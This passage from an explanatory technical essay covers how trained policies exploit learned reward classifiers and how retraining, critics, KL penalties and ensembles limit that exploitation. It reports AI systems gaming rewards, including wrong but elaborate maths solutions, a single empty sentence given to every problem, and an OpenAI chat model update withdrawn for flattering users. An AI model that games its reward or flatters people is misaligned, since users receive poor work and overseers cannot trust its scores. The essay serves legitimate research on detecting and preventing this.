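Under Skywork's classifier, the policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its reward came from the manner of writing, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to problems from the following year's contest and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording. Style therefore accounts for

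$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't mean that it came from better mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so much of that share probably came from content that looked like progress towards a solution.

An ordinary test would have given little warning. When the researchers reworded existing solutions that no policy had optimised, the larger version of Skywork's classifier changed its scores by only 0.02 on average. The classifier's sensitivity to style became important once a policy had moved towards the styles that the classifier overrates. The policy's small size and the difficulty of the problems also mattered, because the policy almost never produced a correct solution that could compete with the bad ones for reward. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation under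 the same condition.

### When the classifier is right about the wrong thing

Trained against Qwen's classifier, the policy ended up giving the same reply to every problem, a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The classifier is built to detect mistakes, and this sentence contains none, so its high score was arguably correct. The fault lay in using "contains no mistake" as the measure of a good solution.

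Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction. A policy can exploit the difference between the reward model and the labels, or the difference between the labels and what people actually want. Their experiments measure only the first, because they treat the gold model's score as the truth. If S is the classifier's score for an output, G the label it was trained to predict, and U the real benefit to the person, then

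$$S - U = (S - G) + (G - U)$$

More labels of the same kind can shrink the first difference, but they leave the second as it was.

Suppose the classifier in the running example predicts clicks instead of usefulness, and predicts them perfectly. Readers click on 10% of useful articles, 2% of ordinary poor ones and 30% of teasers, whose headlines promise something that the text doesn't deliver. The policy starts with 10% useful articles, 89% ordinary poor ones and 1% teasers. The exponential formula gives an optimal policy that chooses 17% useful articles and 13% teasers at β = 0.1, and over 99.9% teasers at β = 0.02. Training has then increased clicks and left readers worse off, even though the classifier made no errors.

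Some well-known faults of language models may partly belong in this category. Wang and colleagues point out that people who compare answers may favour long ones, because length suggests thoroughness, and ones that confirm their own views. If so, a reward model that gives higher scores for length or agreement has learned its labels correctly.

### Recommendations, advertisements and chat

The distinction matters most in commercial systems, where the easiest labels to collect are clicks, viewing time and ratings. *OneRec* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that uses one generative model instead of the usual chain of models that find and rank videos. In a live test on 1% of the main page's traffic, it increased total watch time by 1.21% over the existing system, and by 1.68% after its developers added a stage of training on preferences. The *OneRec Technical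 Report* (2025) covers reinforcement learning with a learned preference score, the P-Score, as the reward. The first two rows below compare the system with and without that reward. The last two compare two training settings in a separate test.

| Test | Watch time | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Score, Kuaishou | +0.21% | +0.26% | +0.17% |
| P-Score, Kuaishou Lite | +0.71% | +0.22% | +0.35% |
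| First training setting | +5.35% | +1.51% | −13.51% |
| Second training setting | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |

The P-Score results are a success of one kind. The score is a prediction, while watch time and the number of videos viewed measure what users did. All three improved on both versions of the app, and there would be no reason to expect that if the recommender had mainly exploited errors in the score. The percentage gains are small, but they come on top of a system that already worked.

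The report describes the figures as "an enhancement in the overall user recommendation experience", but all three measure how much people watched, which doesn't show whether they were better off. In the last two rows, watch time went up by 5% to 6% while people viewed nearly 14% fewer videos, so each view lasted about 22% longer. People may have found videos they wanted to finish, or the system may simply have moved towards longer ones. The change is a large improvement or a large loss depending on whether it is judged by watch time or by views. To decide which judgment is right, Kuaishou would need a different label, such as users' own later opinion of the time they had spent.

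*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, a language model that writes advertising text. The team trained a reward model on how advertisements perform, used it to train AdLlama, and ran an A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups. Testing on real clicks is a sound check for classifier error, because text that only fools the reward model won't attract clicks. A click may also be close to the right label for the advertiser, who pays to be noticed, but it is a much weaker measure of whether the person who clicked found a useful product or wasted their time.

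The best-known case of a badly chosen label in a chat system is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

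Quality suffered in this case, but the record doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its explanation doesn't establish that any classifier misjudged what users would rate highly. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer may accurately record what the user liked at that moment. OpenAI's small-scale tests with users before the release had also looked good, although some of its expert testers, who were applying a different standard from the users, had felt that something was slightly off. If people enjoy flattery when they rate an answer, they are likely to enjoy it in an A/B test too, so such a test is unlikely to expose the fault.

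## What happens when the classifier is retrained on the policy's own output?

A fixed classifier keeps its errors for the whole run. The alternative is to retrain it during the run on the policy's recent outputs. If the policy has found a loophole, those outputs contain many examples of it, and with correct labels the classifier can learn to reject them. The policy then loses the reward for that loophole and moves to whatever now scores highest, which may be good work or another loophole.

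### Closing loopholes one at a time

Suppose the classifier in the running example has four loopholes instead of one. They make up 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 of the articles the starting policy chooses, and all four score 1.00. In each round, the policy trains to its optimum at β = 0.01, with the KL penalty still measured from the original starting policy. A careful reader then labels a sample of its articles, and retraining lowers the score of the most common loophole to 0.02 without changing any other score.

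| Loopholes closed | Useful | Most common remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 90% |
| One | 4% | 87% |
| Two | 29% | 64% |
| Three | 82% | 18% |
| Four | over 99.9% | none |

The first repair to the classifier barely helps the reader, because the policy switches almost entirely to the next loophole. Later repairs help much more, because each remaining loophole starts out a tenth as common as the one before it.

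Training also makes the errors easy to find. A reader would have to check about a million of the starting policy's articles to find one that uses the rarest loophole. After three rounds, 18% of the articles use it, so a sample of 20 has a 98% chance of including at least one.

This example is favourable because the labels are correct, each repair leaves the other scores unchanged, and the loopholes run out. If the original one-in-a-thousand frequency were split equally among 100 loopholes, useful articles would stay in the minority until the engineer had closed all 100. The engineer also has to keep the old examples when retraining, because a classifier trained only on the latest output could again give high scores to a loophole that the policy has abandoned, and the policy could then return to it.

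The labels are the expensive part of the loop, and methods for retraining differ mainly in where they get them.

### Labelling everything the policy does as failure

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a training loop that needs no new human labels. The method, VICE, starts with examples of success, such as camera images of a finished task. In each round, the policy acts, and the classifier is trained to separate the success examples, labelled 1, from the states the policy has just visited, labelled 0. The policy then trains on a reward computed from the updated classifier. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, that state is added to the next round's training data with the label 0.

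Retraining the classifier on the policy's own output resembles training a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator and the classifier as the discriminator, as Luo and colleagues note in describing the VICE option in their robot software, SERL. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to full demonstrations, training a discriminator to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's. VICE needs only examples of the desired outcome, so the user doesn't have to know how to perform the task.

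Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. The fixed classifier had learned to separate the success examples from states that a random policy reached. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives each method's average final distance from the goal over five runs, using the version that rewards the policy for being at the goal at every time step.

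| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a point 3 metres away on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object to a goal, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task and the true signal on two, although the walking results varied widely between runs. Fu and colleagues attribute the wins over the true signal to the shape of the reward. The true signal gives a policy no guidance until it reaches the goal region, whereas the classifier's score can rise as the policy gets closer. The results therefore don't show how much of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier came from closing loopholes rather than from better guidance.

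### Why good work loses its score

When the classifier is retrained on the policy's own output, some of the labels are wrong. Once the policy starts to succeed, its successes are added to the training data labeled as failures, and the classifier learns to score them lower.

Let e be the frequency of a particular state among the success examples and v its frequency among the policy's visits, and suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives the state a score D, the state's contribution to the cross-entropy loss is

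$$-e \log D - v \log(1 - D)$$

The derivative with respect to D is zero when e/D = v/(1 − D), so the score with the lowest loss is

$$D = \frac{e}{e + v}$$

The classifier gives 0 to any state that the policy visits but that never occurs among the examples. This closes loopholes, but it also means that genuine successes of a kind that the examples lack score 0. Even a success that does occur among the examples scores only 1/2 when the policy visits it as often as it occurs there, and 1/3 when the policy visits it twice as often.

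Suppose half the example articles are step-by-step guides and half are explanations, all of them useful. A policy that writes only useful guides has v = 1 and e = 0.5 for guides, so they score 1/3. An explanation would score 1, because the policy never writes any. The classifier therefore pushes the policy towards the mixture of articles in the examples. Once the policy reaches that mixture, every article scores 1/2 and the classifier no longer pushes it to change. This result is right for imitation, Fu and colleagues' stated aim, but wrong if this reader needs guides.

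VICE's own classifier has a special form that removes part of the problem. It computes

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where s is the state, a is the action and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking it. The classifier learns only p_θ. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ − log π. Setting D to its ideal value and solving gives p_θ(s, a) = e(s, a)/v(s), where v(s) is the frequency with which the policy visits the state. For a system that writes one article per request, v(s) is just the frequency of the request, which training doesn't change. The learned part of the score then stays the same however good the policy becomes. A robot's actions determine which states it visits, so for a robot p_θ still falls in states that the policy visits more often.

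The formula also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a network can keep lowering its loss in other ways when successes from the two sources look alike. Xu and Denil describe how the discriminator in GAIL comes to rely on details unrelated to the task, such as differences in lighting. When they trained a simulated arm to lift an object, the discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations by the same expert. A policy that copied the expert perfectly could therefore have received a low reward.

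### Treating the policy's output as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's output as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportion, instead of labelling all of it as failure. They train the classifier on this mixture using positive-unlabelled learning.

Let η be the share of successes in the policy's output. Let R¹(P) be the classifier's average loss on the success examples when their label is 1, and R⁰(P) its average loss on the same examples if their label were 0. R⁰(U) is the average loss on the policy's unlabelled output with the label 0, and R⁰(N) is the average loss on the failures within that output, if someone could pick them out. With full labels, the classifier would minimise ηR¹(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N). Nobody knows which outputs belong in N, but the unlabelled output is a mixture of successes and failures, so

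$$R^0(U) = \eta R^0(P) + (1-\eta) R^0(N)$$

Solving for the last term and substituting gives a loss that needs no labelled failures:

$$R_{PU} = \eta R^1(P) + R^0(U) - \eta R^0(P)$$

The subtraction cancels the penalty that the classifier would otherwise pay for accepting the policy's successes.

Repeating the earlier calculation with this loss gives an ideal score of D = ηe/v. This is the fraction of visits to the state that are successes, if the policy's successes are distributed like the examples. Under that condition, a state that occurs only in successes has v = ηe and a score of 1, no matter how often the policy succeeds. The policy that writes only useful guides doesn't meet the condition, because only half the examples are guides. Its η is 1 and its ideal score is 0.5, which is better than 1/3 but still too low.

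A flexible network can abuse the subtracted term. Because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, the network can make R_PU hugely negative just by memorising the examples. Yet R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P) is an estimate of (1 − η)R⁰(N), and a true cross-entropy loss can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore adopt a correction by Kiryo and colleagues, with a small tolerance c:

$$\tilde R_{PU} = \eta R^1(P) + \max\left(-c,\; R^0(U) - \eta R^0(P)\right)$$

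When the second part falls below −c, their algorithm reverses the update to push it back up.

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and on a simulated arm that had to lift an object or stack two cubes. On the walker, all versions came close to the expert. On the lifting task, with 50 demonstrations, GAIL without extra regularisation failed from the beginning. The corrected method learned faster than a heavily regularised GAIL and came close to the expert. On the stacking task, with 200 demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected method reached a much higher peak but fell short of the best possible performance. Its performance eventually levelled off and declined in both arm tasks, so the correction delayed overfitting but didn't prevent it. Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabelled learning to withhold reward from states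 far from the labelled data.

The method's weak point is η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed at a value they chose by trying several. At 0.5 the discriminator classified both held-out demonstrations and known failures correctly, but it rejected nearly everything at lower values and accepted nearly everything at higher ones. The formula for the ideal score explains this, because an η that is five times too high multiplies every score by five, up to the limit of 1. An image that shows a real success one time in five would then get a score of 1. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the method fixes roughly how much of the output the classifier should accept, but that which outputs it accepts depends on how the classifier generalises.

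Neither VICE nor this correction adds new gold labels to the training data. The success examples are the only gold labels, and η is an assumption that replaces labels on the policy's output. Choosing η by experiment requires an independent measure of success, so that step can use gold labels again.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues bring a person back into training, but only to label a few states. At fixed intervals, their system shows the person the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether it is a success. The system then adds the answer to the training data and trains the classifier further. A run on a physical robot used 25 to 75 labels, or one for every 250 to 500 states the robot visited.

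These questions worked better than the common rule of asking about the examples the classifier is least sure of, which for a yes-or-no question means scores near 0.5. In the running example, loophole articles score 1.00, so that rule would choose them last. Asking about the highest-scoring article finds a loophole article as soon as the policy produces one. Singh and colleagues add that failures are plentiful in most tasks, so asking about uncertain states mostly yields more failures.

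They also combined the questions with VICE. When the person confirms a success, the system adds it to the success examples. A reported failure adds nothing, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. In the formula e/(e + v), the confirmations raise e for kinds of success that the policy has begun to reach. If one kind is missing from the 80 original examples and the policy reaches it in half its visits, ten confirmations would raise e from 0 to 0.11 and the ideal score from 0 to 0.18. The correction is partial, but the policy now gets some reward for a success that VICE alone would have treated as a failure.

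On the physical robot, training for each task started from 80 images of success and took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table gives the success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

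Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, so the table doesn't show that the combined method is perfect. The contrast with the fixed classifier is still large, and it appears in all three tasks.

Exploitation may not be the only reason the fixed classifier failed. In simulation, Singh and colleagues also trained policies on the true success signal, which no policy can exploit. On a door-opening task, policies trained on either the fixed classifier or the true signal almost never succeeded, while VICE with questions succeeded nearly every time. The retrained classifiers must therefore have helped the policy find the goal as well as preventing exploitation. The researchers had smoothed the classifiers' scores by training on blends of pairs of images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so that the score would rise gradually as the policy approached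 success.

### Whether the loop settles down

Retraining the classifier to fix its errors could go on indefinitely. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder et al., 2018) describes the Dirac-GAN, an adversarial game that never settles even though it has only two parameters. Every real example in it is the number 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator scores a number x as ψx.

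The policy, as the generator, changes θ to raise its score, and the classifier changes ψ to lower the score of the policy's output relative to the examples, which always score 0. In continuous time, with the sign of ψ chosen so that a high score means acceptance, the updates are

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = c\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -c\,\theta$$

where c is a positive factor common to both. The only point at which neither changes is θ = ψ = 0, where the policy matches the examples and the classifier cannot tell them apart. But the squared distance from that point never shrinks:

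$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = 2c\,\theta\psi - 2c\,\psi\theta = 0$$

The two parameters therefore circle the solution forever. Each time θ passes through 0 the policy is exactly right, but ψ is then farthest from 0, so the classifier still rewards the policy for moving θ further in the same direction. Real training takes finite steps. If both parameters update at once with step size h, each step multiplies their squared distance from the solution by 1 + h²c², so they spiral outward. If they update in turn, the system moves in stable cycles, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018).

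One remedy is to penalise the size of the score's slope, which adds −γψ to the classifier's update, where γ is the penalty's weight. The squared distance to the solution then changes at the rate −2γψ², which is never positive, so the system spirals inwards. The review reports Mescheder and colleagues' proof that training with a penalty of this kind converges for small learning rates if it starts close enough to a solution. It also reports that another popular gradient penalty does not stop the cycling in the two-parameter example. These results show that prompt and accurate updates to the classifier are not enough to make the loop settle, though they don't guarantee that a robot or a language model will converge.

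Another condition for convergence comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data on which they later train. Suppose that changing the classifier by a small amount δ changes the retrained policy's output by at most εδ, and that changing the training data by x changes the retrained classifier by at most Lx. Each round then multiplies the difference between two classifiers by at most εL. If εL is less than 1, successive classifiers get closer together and the loop converges to a single stable point. With εL = 0.5, the change in the eleventh round is at most 0.1% of the change in the first. If εL is greater than 1, the loop may still converge, or it may oscillate.

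Strong optimisation, meaning a small β, makes this condition harder to meet. Under the KL optimum, if a kind of output has share p and its score rises slightly, its share grows at the rate p(1 − p)/β. The maximum rate is 1/(4β), which is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 0.01. With a smaller β, the policy moves further in response to each repair, so the next classifier's training data differs more from the previous one's.

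A stable point can still be a bad one. At a stable point, retraining cannot improve the classifier's fit to the policy's output, and the policy is the best response to that classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects short articles, some of which are the best available. The policy stops choosing short articles, so the reader never labels any, and retraining never corrects the error. Labels on the policy's own output therefore tend to remove false positives, which the policy keeps producing, but leave false negatives in place. Singh and colleagues' questions have the same limitation, because they concern only the highest-scoring states.

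### Language-model critics that train with the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh gold labels for every reward. The policy writes free-form text, such as a short biography, which is good only if every claim in it is true. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so a second language model, the critic, picks one claim that it predicts is false, and an external tool checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is true, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. Both models then train on the results.

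The reasoning behind this is that a text meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R(c) is 1 when the text satisfies requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{all requirements satisfied}\} = \min_c R(c)$$

A perfect critic would always find a failed requirement if there was one, so a single check would be as informative as checking everything. The critic chooses what to check but doesn't supply the score, so it isn't a reward classifier and a policy can't earn reward from it directly. The policy can still earn reward by making false claims that the critic fails to pick for checking.

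Before training, 65.3% of the claims an 8-billion-parameter model made in eight-sentence biographies were correct. Training with the critic raised this to 88.9% and used about 77,000 checks. Checking every claim raised it to 86.7% and used about 439,000. A fixed reward model, which needed no checks during training, raised it to 72.3%. In training with the critic, accuracy first dipped to 64.1% while the critic was still poor at finding errors.

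To see whether the critic had to keep learning, Wu and colleagues froze it in a separate experiment with a smaller model. They also replaced the check's results with random ones.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random results in place of the check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

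Training on random check results left the policy slightly worse than it started, so the critic is of no use without a reliable check. The policy trained with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct claims than the one whose critic kept training, but it wrote fewer claims than the untrained model. With the critic that kept training, the policy wrote about five more claims per biography, and 78% of the extra ones were correct. Which result is better depends on how much the reader values extra facts over a lower risk of error. The frozen critic did become easier to evade, since about 80% of the claims it picked late in training were true, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training.

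Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the policy wrote programs and the critic proposed tests for them. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. These final scores differ by only two problems, so the fall in the frozen critic's detection rate is stronger evidence that its policy had adapted to it.

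In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrain a reward model without new gold labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the answer's text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes internally while processing the answer. These hidden states change as the policy changes, and the reward model can adapt to them. To limit computation, R2M retrains only the part of the reward model that processes the hidden states and the part that outputs the score.

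R2M trains the reward model on labels derived from that model's own scores. For each request, the policy writes a group of answers, and R2M labels the highest-scoring one the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the main part of the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). This loss falls as Δ grows, so each update pushes the two scores further apart whether or not the reward model ranked the answers correctly. A second part of the loss further sharpens the differences within the group.

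In the running example, such a loop would make matters worse once the loophole had begun to spread. At the start, 0.8% of groups of eight articles contain a loophole article, so nearly all pairs that include a useful article are labelled correctly. When loophole articles make up 10% of the output, 57% of groups contain at least one, and a loophole article wins in almost all of those groups. Retraining then teaches the classifier to prefer loophole articles more strongly.

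The experiments don't show this kind of collapse. The table gives results for RLOO with a fixed reward model and three alternatives. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the others in its group. All figures are the percentage of comparisons the policy's answers won. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter model and are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
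|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on gold labels beforehand, then fixed | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Retrained on its own rankings, without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. Its reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3% before R2M to 78.6% after training with the chat model. Much of R2M's gain seems to come from the hidden states, because replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model. Huang and colleagues had found that answers with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states, so the states may carry information about quality that the reward model does not extract from the text.

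Retraining on the reward model's own rankings without the hidden states helped in chat but lowered the result for summaries by more than eight points. Those rankings may not have caused the drop, since further training on gold labels beforehand lowered the result by almost the same amount. R2M's higher rewards during training are weak evidence of quality, because its loss is designed to widen the differences between scores. Its chat results are better evidence because they come from a separate automated judge, though that judge may share some of the reward model's preferences.

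The rankings that R2M trains on were probably right more often than not, because the best and worst answers in a group are easier to tell apart than two similar ones. Training on them could therefore improve a reward model that was already fairly accurate. But if the reward model consistently scored some kind of bad answer too highly, its rankings would repeat the error, and only labels from outside the loop could contradict them.

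## How can exploitation of a fixed classifier be limited and detected?

Fresh labels are expensive, so in many training runs engineers keep the classifier fixed despite its errors. They can still limit how much reward the policy gets from those errors, or how much the policy can change to get it. Every such method has settings, and choosing them well usually requires some gold labels.

### Choosing β

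The KL penalty is the usual restraint. Suppose optimisation has removed nearly all the ordinary poor articles from the running example. Under the exponential reweighting formula, loophole articles then stay below a share s of the output if

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{r_L - r_U}{\log\left(\dfrac{s}{1-s}\cdot\dfrac{\pi_0(U)}{\pi_0(L)}\right)}$$

For a limit of 5%, this is 0.10/log 5.26, or about 0.06. A very large β also does harm, because the policy keeps producing the ordinary poor articles. Useful articles make up at least 90% of the optimal policy's output for any β between about 0.042 and 0.19, so an engineer who knew the numbers in this example would have a wide range of values to choose from.

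Engineers seldom know the loophole's score advantage and starting frequency, which the formula requires, because they would have to find the loophole before they could measure them. The result also depends heavily on these numbers. If loophole articles were ten times as common at the start, keeping them below 5% would require a β of about 0.47, and the policy would then choose useful articles only 40% of the time. The numbers also vary between requests, while a run normally uses the same β for every request.

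A value of β that worked in one project is a poor guide for another, because β has the same units as the reward. If every score is ten times as large, β must also be ten times as large to give the same policy. Some training programs instead adjust β until the KL divergence reaches a target, but a small change in the target can matter a lot. In the running example, 2.6% of the articles the optimal policy produces are loophole articles at a divergence of 2.29, and 10% are at 2.44.

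Engineers try several values of β and compare the resulting policies on gold labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* did this with a large reward model as the gold label and a quarter of the training labels reversed. With a single small reward model, β had to be raised to 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling late in training, and the policy ended up noticeably worse than it could have been. By contrast, Raychev and colleagues found that their story-writing policies kept improving as they weakened the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and holds back good changes to the policy along with bad ones.

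### Heavy-tailed errors

For some reward models, no KL penalty is strong enough to guarantee a good result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

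Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. Only one output in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% adds about 15 to the average score, at a divergence of 0.15. Raising the share of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, at a divergence of 0.0003. The second policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, so if true quality is light-tailed, the two policies have almost the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The exponential formula also fails here, because its constant Z is infinite for every β.

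The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normal, so light-tailed. They then searched directly for text that this reward model overrates. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

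A reward classifier that pays out its probability p can't have heavy tails, because p never exceeds 1. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how much reward a small change in the policy can bring:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[p] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[p]\,\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)/2}$$

At a divergence of 0.0003, the average score can rise by at most 0.012. The reward log p has no upper tail either, since it never exceeds 0. The log-odds has no upper limit, so whether its upper tail is heavy depends on the outputs. The classifier that counted headings gave an article with k headings a log-odds of 2(k − 3). The log-odds would be heavy-tailed if the share of articles with more than k headings fell as a power of k, and light-tailed if the share fell exponentially. In both cases, p would be light-tailed. Real articles have a maximum length, so no tail is infinite,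 but Kwa and colleagues note that a distribution can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

Converting the log-odds to a probability therefore rules out this failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits, but a yes-or-no gold label has no large values for a cap to remove. The conversion has to apply to each output's score. Capping only the average score makes matters worse, because once the average is near its cap, the policy gains most by reducing its divergence from the starting policy, which returns its quality to the starting level.

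Ordinary exploitation is still possible when the score is bounded. With scores between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply an output's probability by at most e^(1/β), but that limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Exploitation is also possible when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed and quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality depend on each other. In their example, outputs of middling quality have large random errors and all others have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but middling outputs get the highest scores, so selecting for score stops improving quality.

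### Combining several classifiers

An engineer can train several reward models and pay the policy only for what they agree on. If R₁, …, R_k are their scores for an output, two cautious ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{low}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2$$

where R̄ is the average score and λ sets the cost of disagreement. The plain average offers less protection when scores are unbounded. Suppose one of five classifiers gives an article with twenty headings a log-odds of 34 and the other four give it −3.89. The average is 3.69, above the 2.20 that a useful article gets, while the lowest score is −3.89.

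Using the lowest score from several classifiers as the reward works well if their errors are independent. If each of five classifiers accepts 20% of some kind of bad article, only 0.03% of those articles get past all five. But this rule also rejects more useful articles. If each classifier wrongly rejects 5% of them, at least one of the five rejects 23%.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Under best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score didn't fall with either cautious rule. It ended about 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules alone reduced the fall, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of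 what a single model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but they gave different scores to the outputs of policies that had trained against one of them. Ensembles helped most when their members came from different language models. In best-of-n selection, the summary chosen by such an ensemble was better than the starting policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members came from the same language model and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways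 of combining scores.

Even in the most varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy they became shorter and dropped their numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because its members gave similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same preferences extrapolate in the same direction once the policy has moved far from the data. Five classifiers that had learned to count headings would all accept the article with twenty headings, and their disagreement would be close to zero.

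Each member also takes memory and computing time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving the members one shared network with separate final layers, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs no ensemble. But members that share most of their network probably share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison consistent with this, in which members with small trained additions throughout the network resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in a final layer.

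### Paying only where the labels are representative

Xu and Denil attack the problem of unfamiliar outputs directly. Alongside a fixed reward model r, which gives no negative scores, they train a second classifier D to recognise states like those in the reward model's training data. The policy earns

$$\hat r(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They train D with the positive-unlabelled method they also applied to imitation. The reward model's training states are the positive examples, and the policy's states are an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. D keeps learning during the run while the reward model stays fixed.

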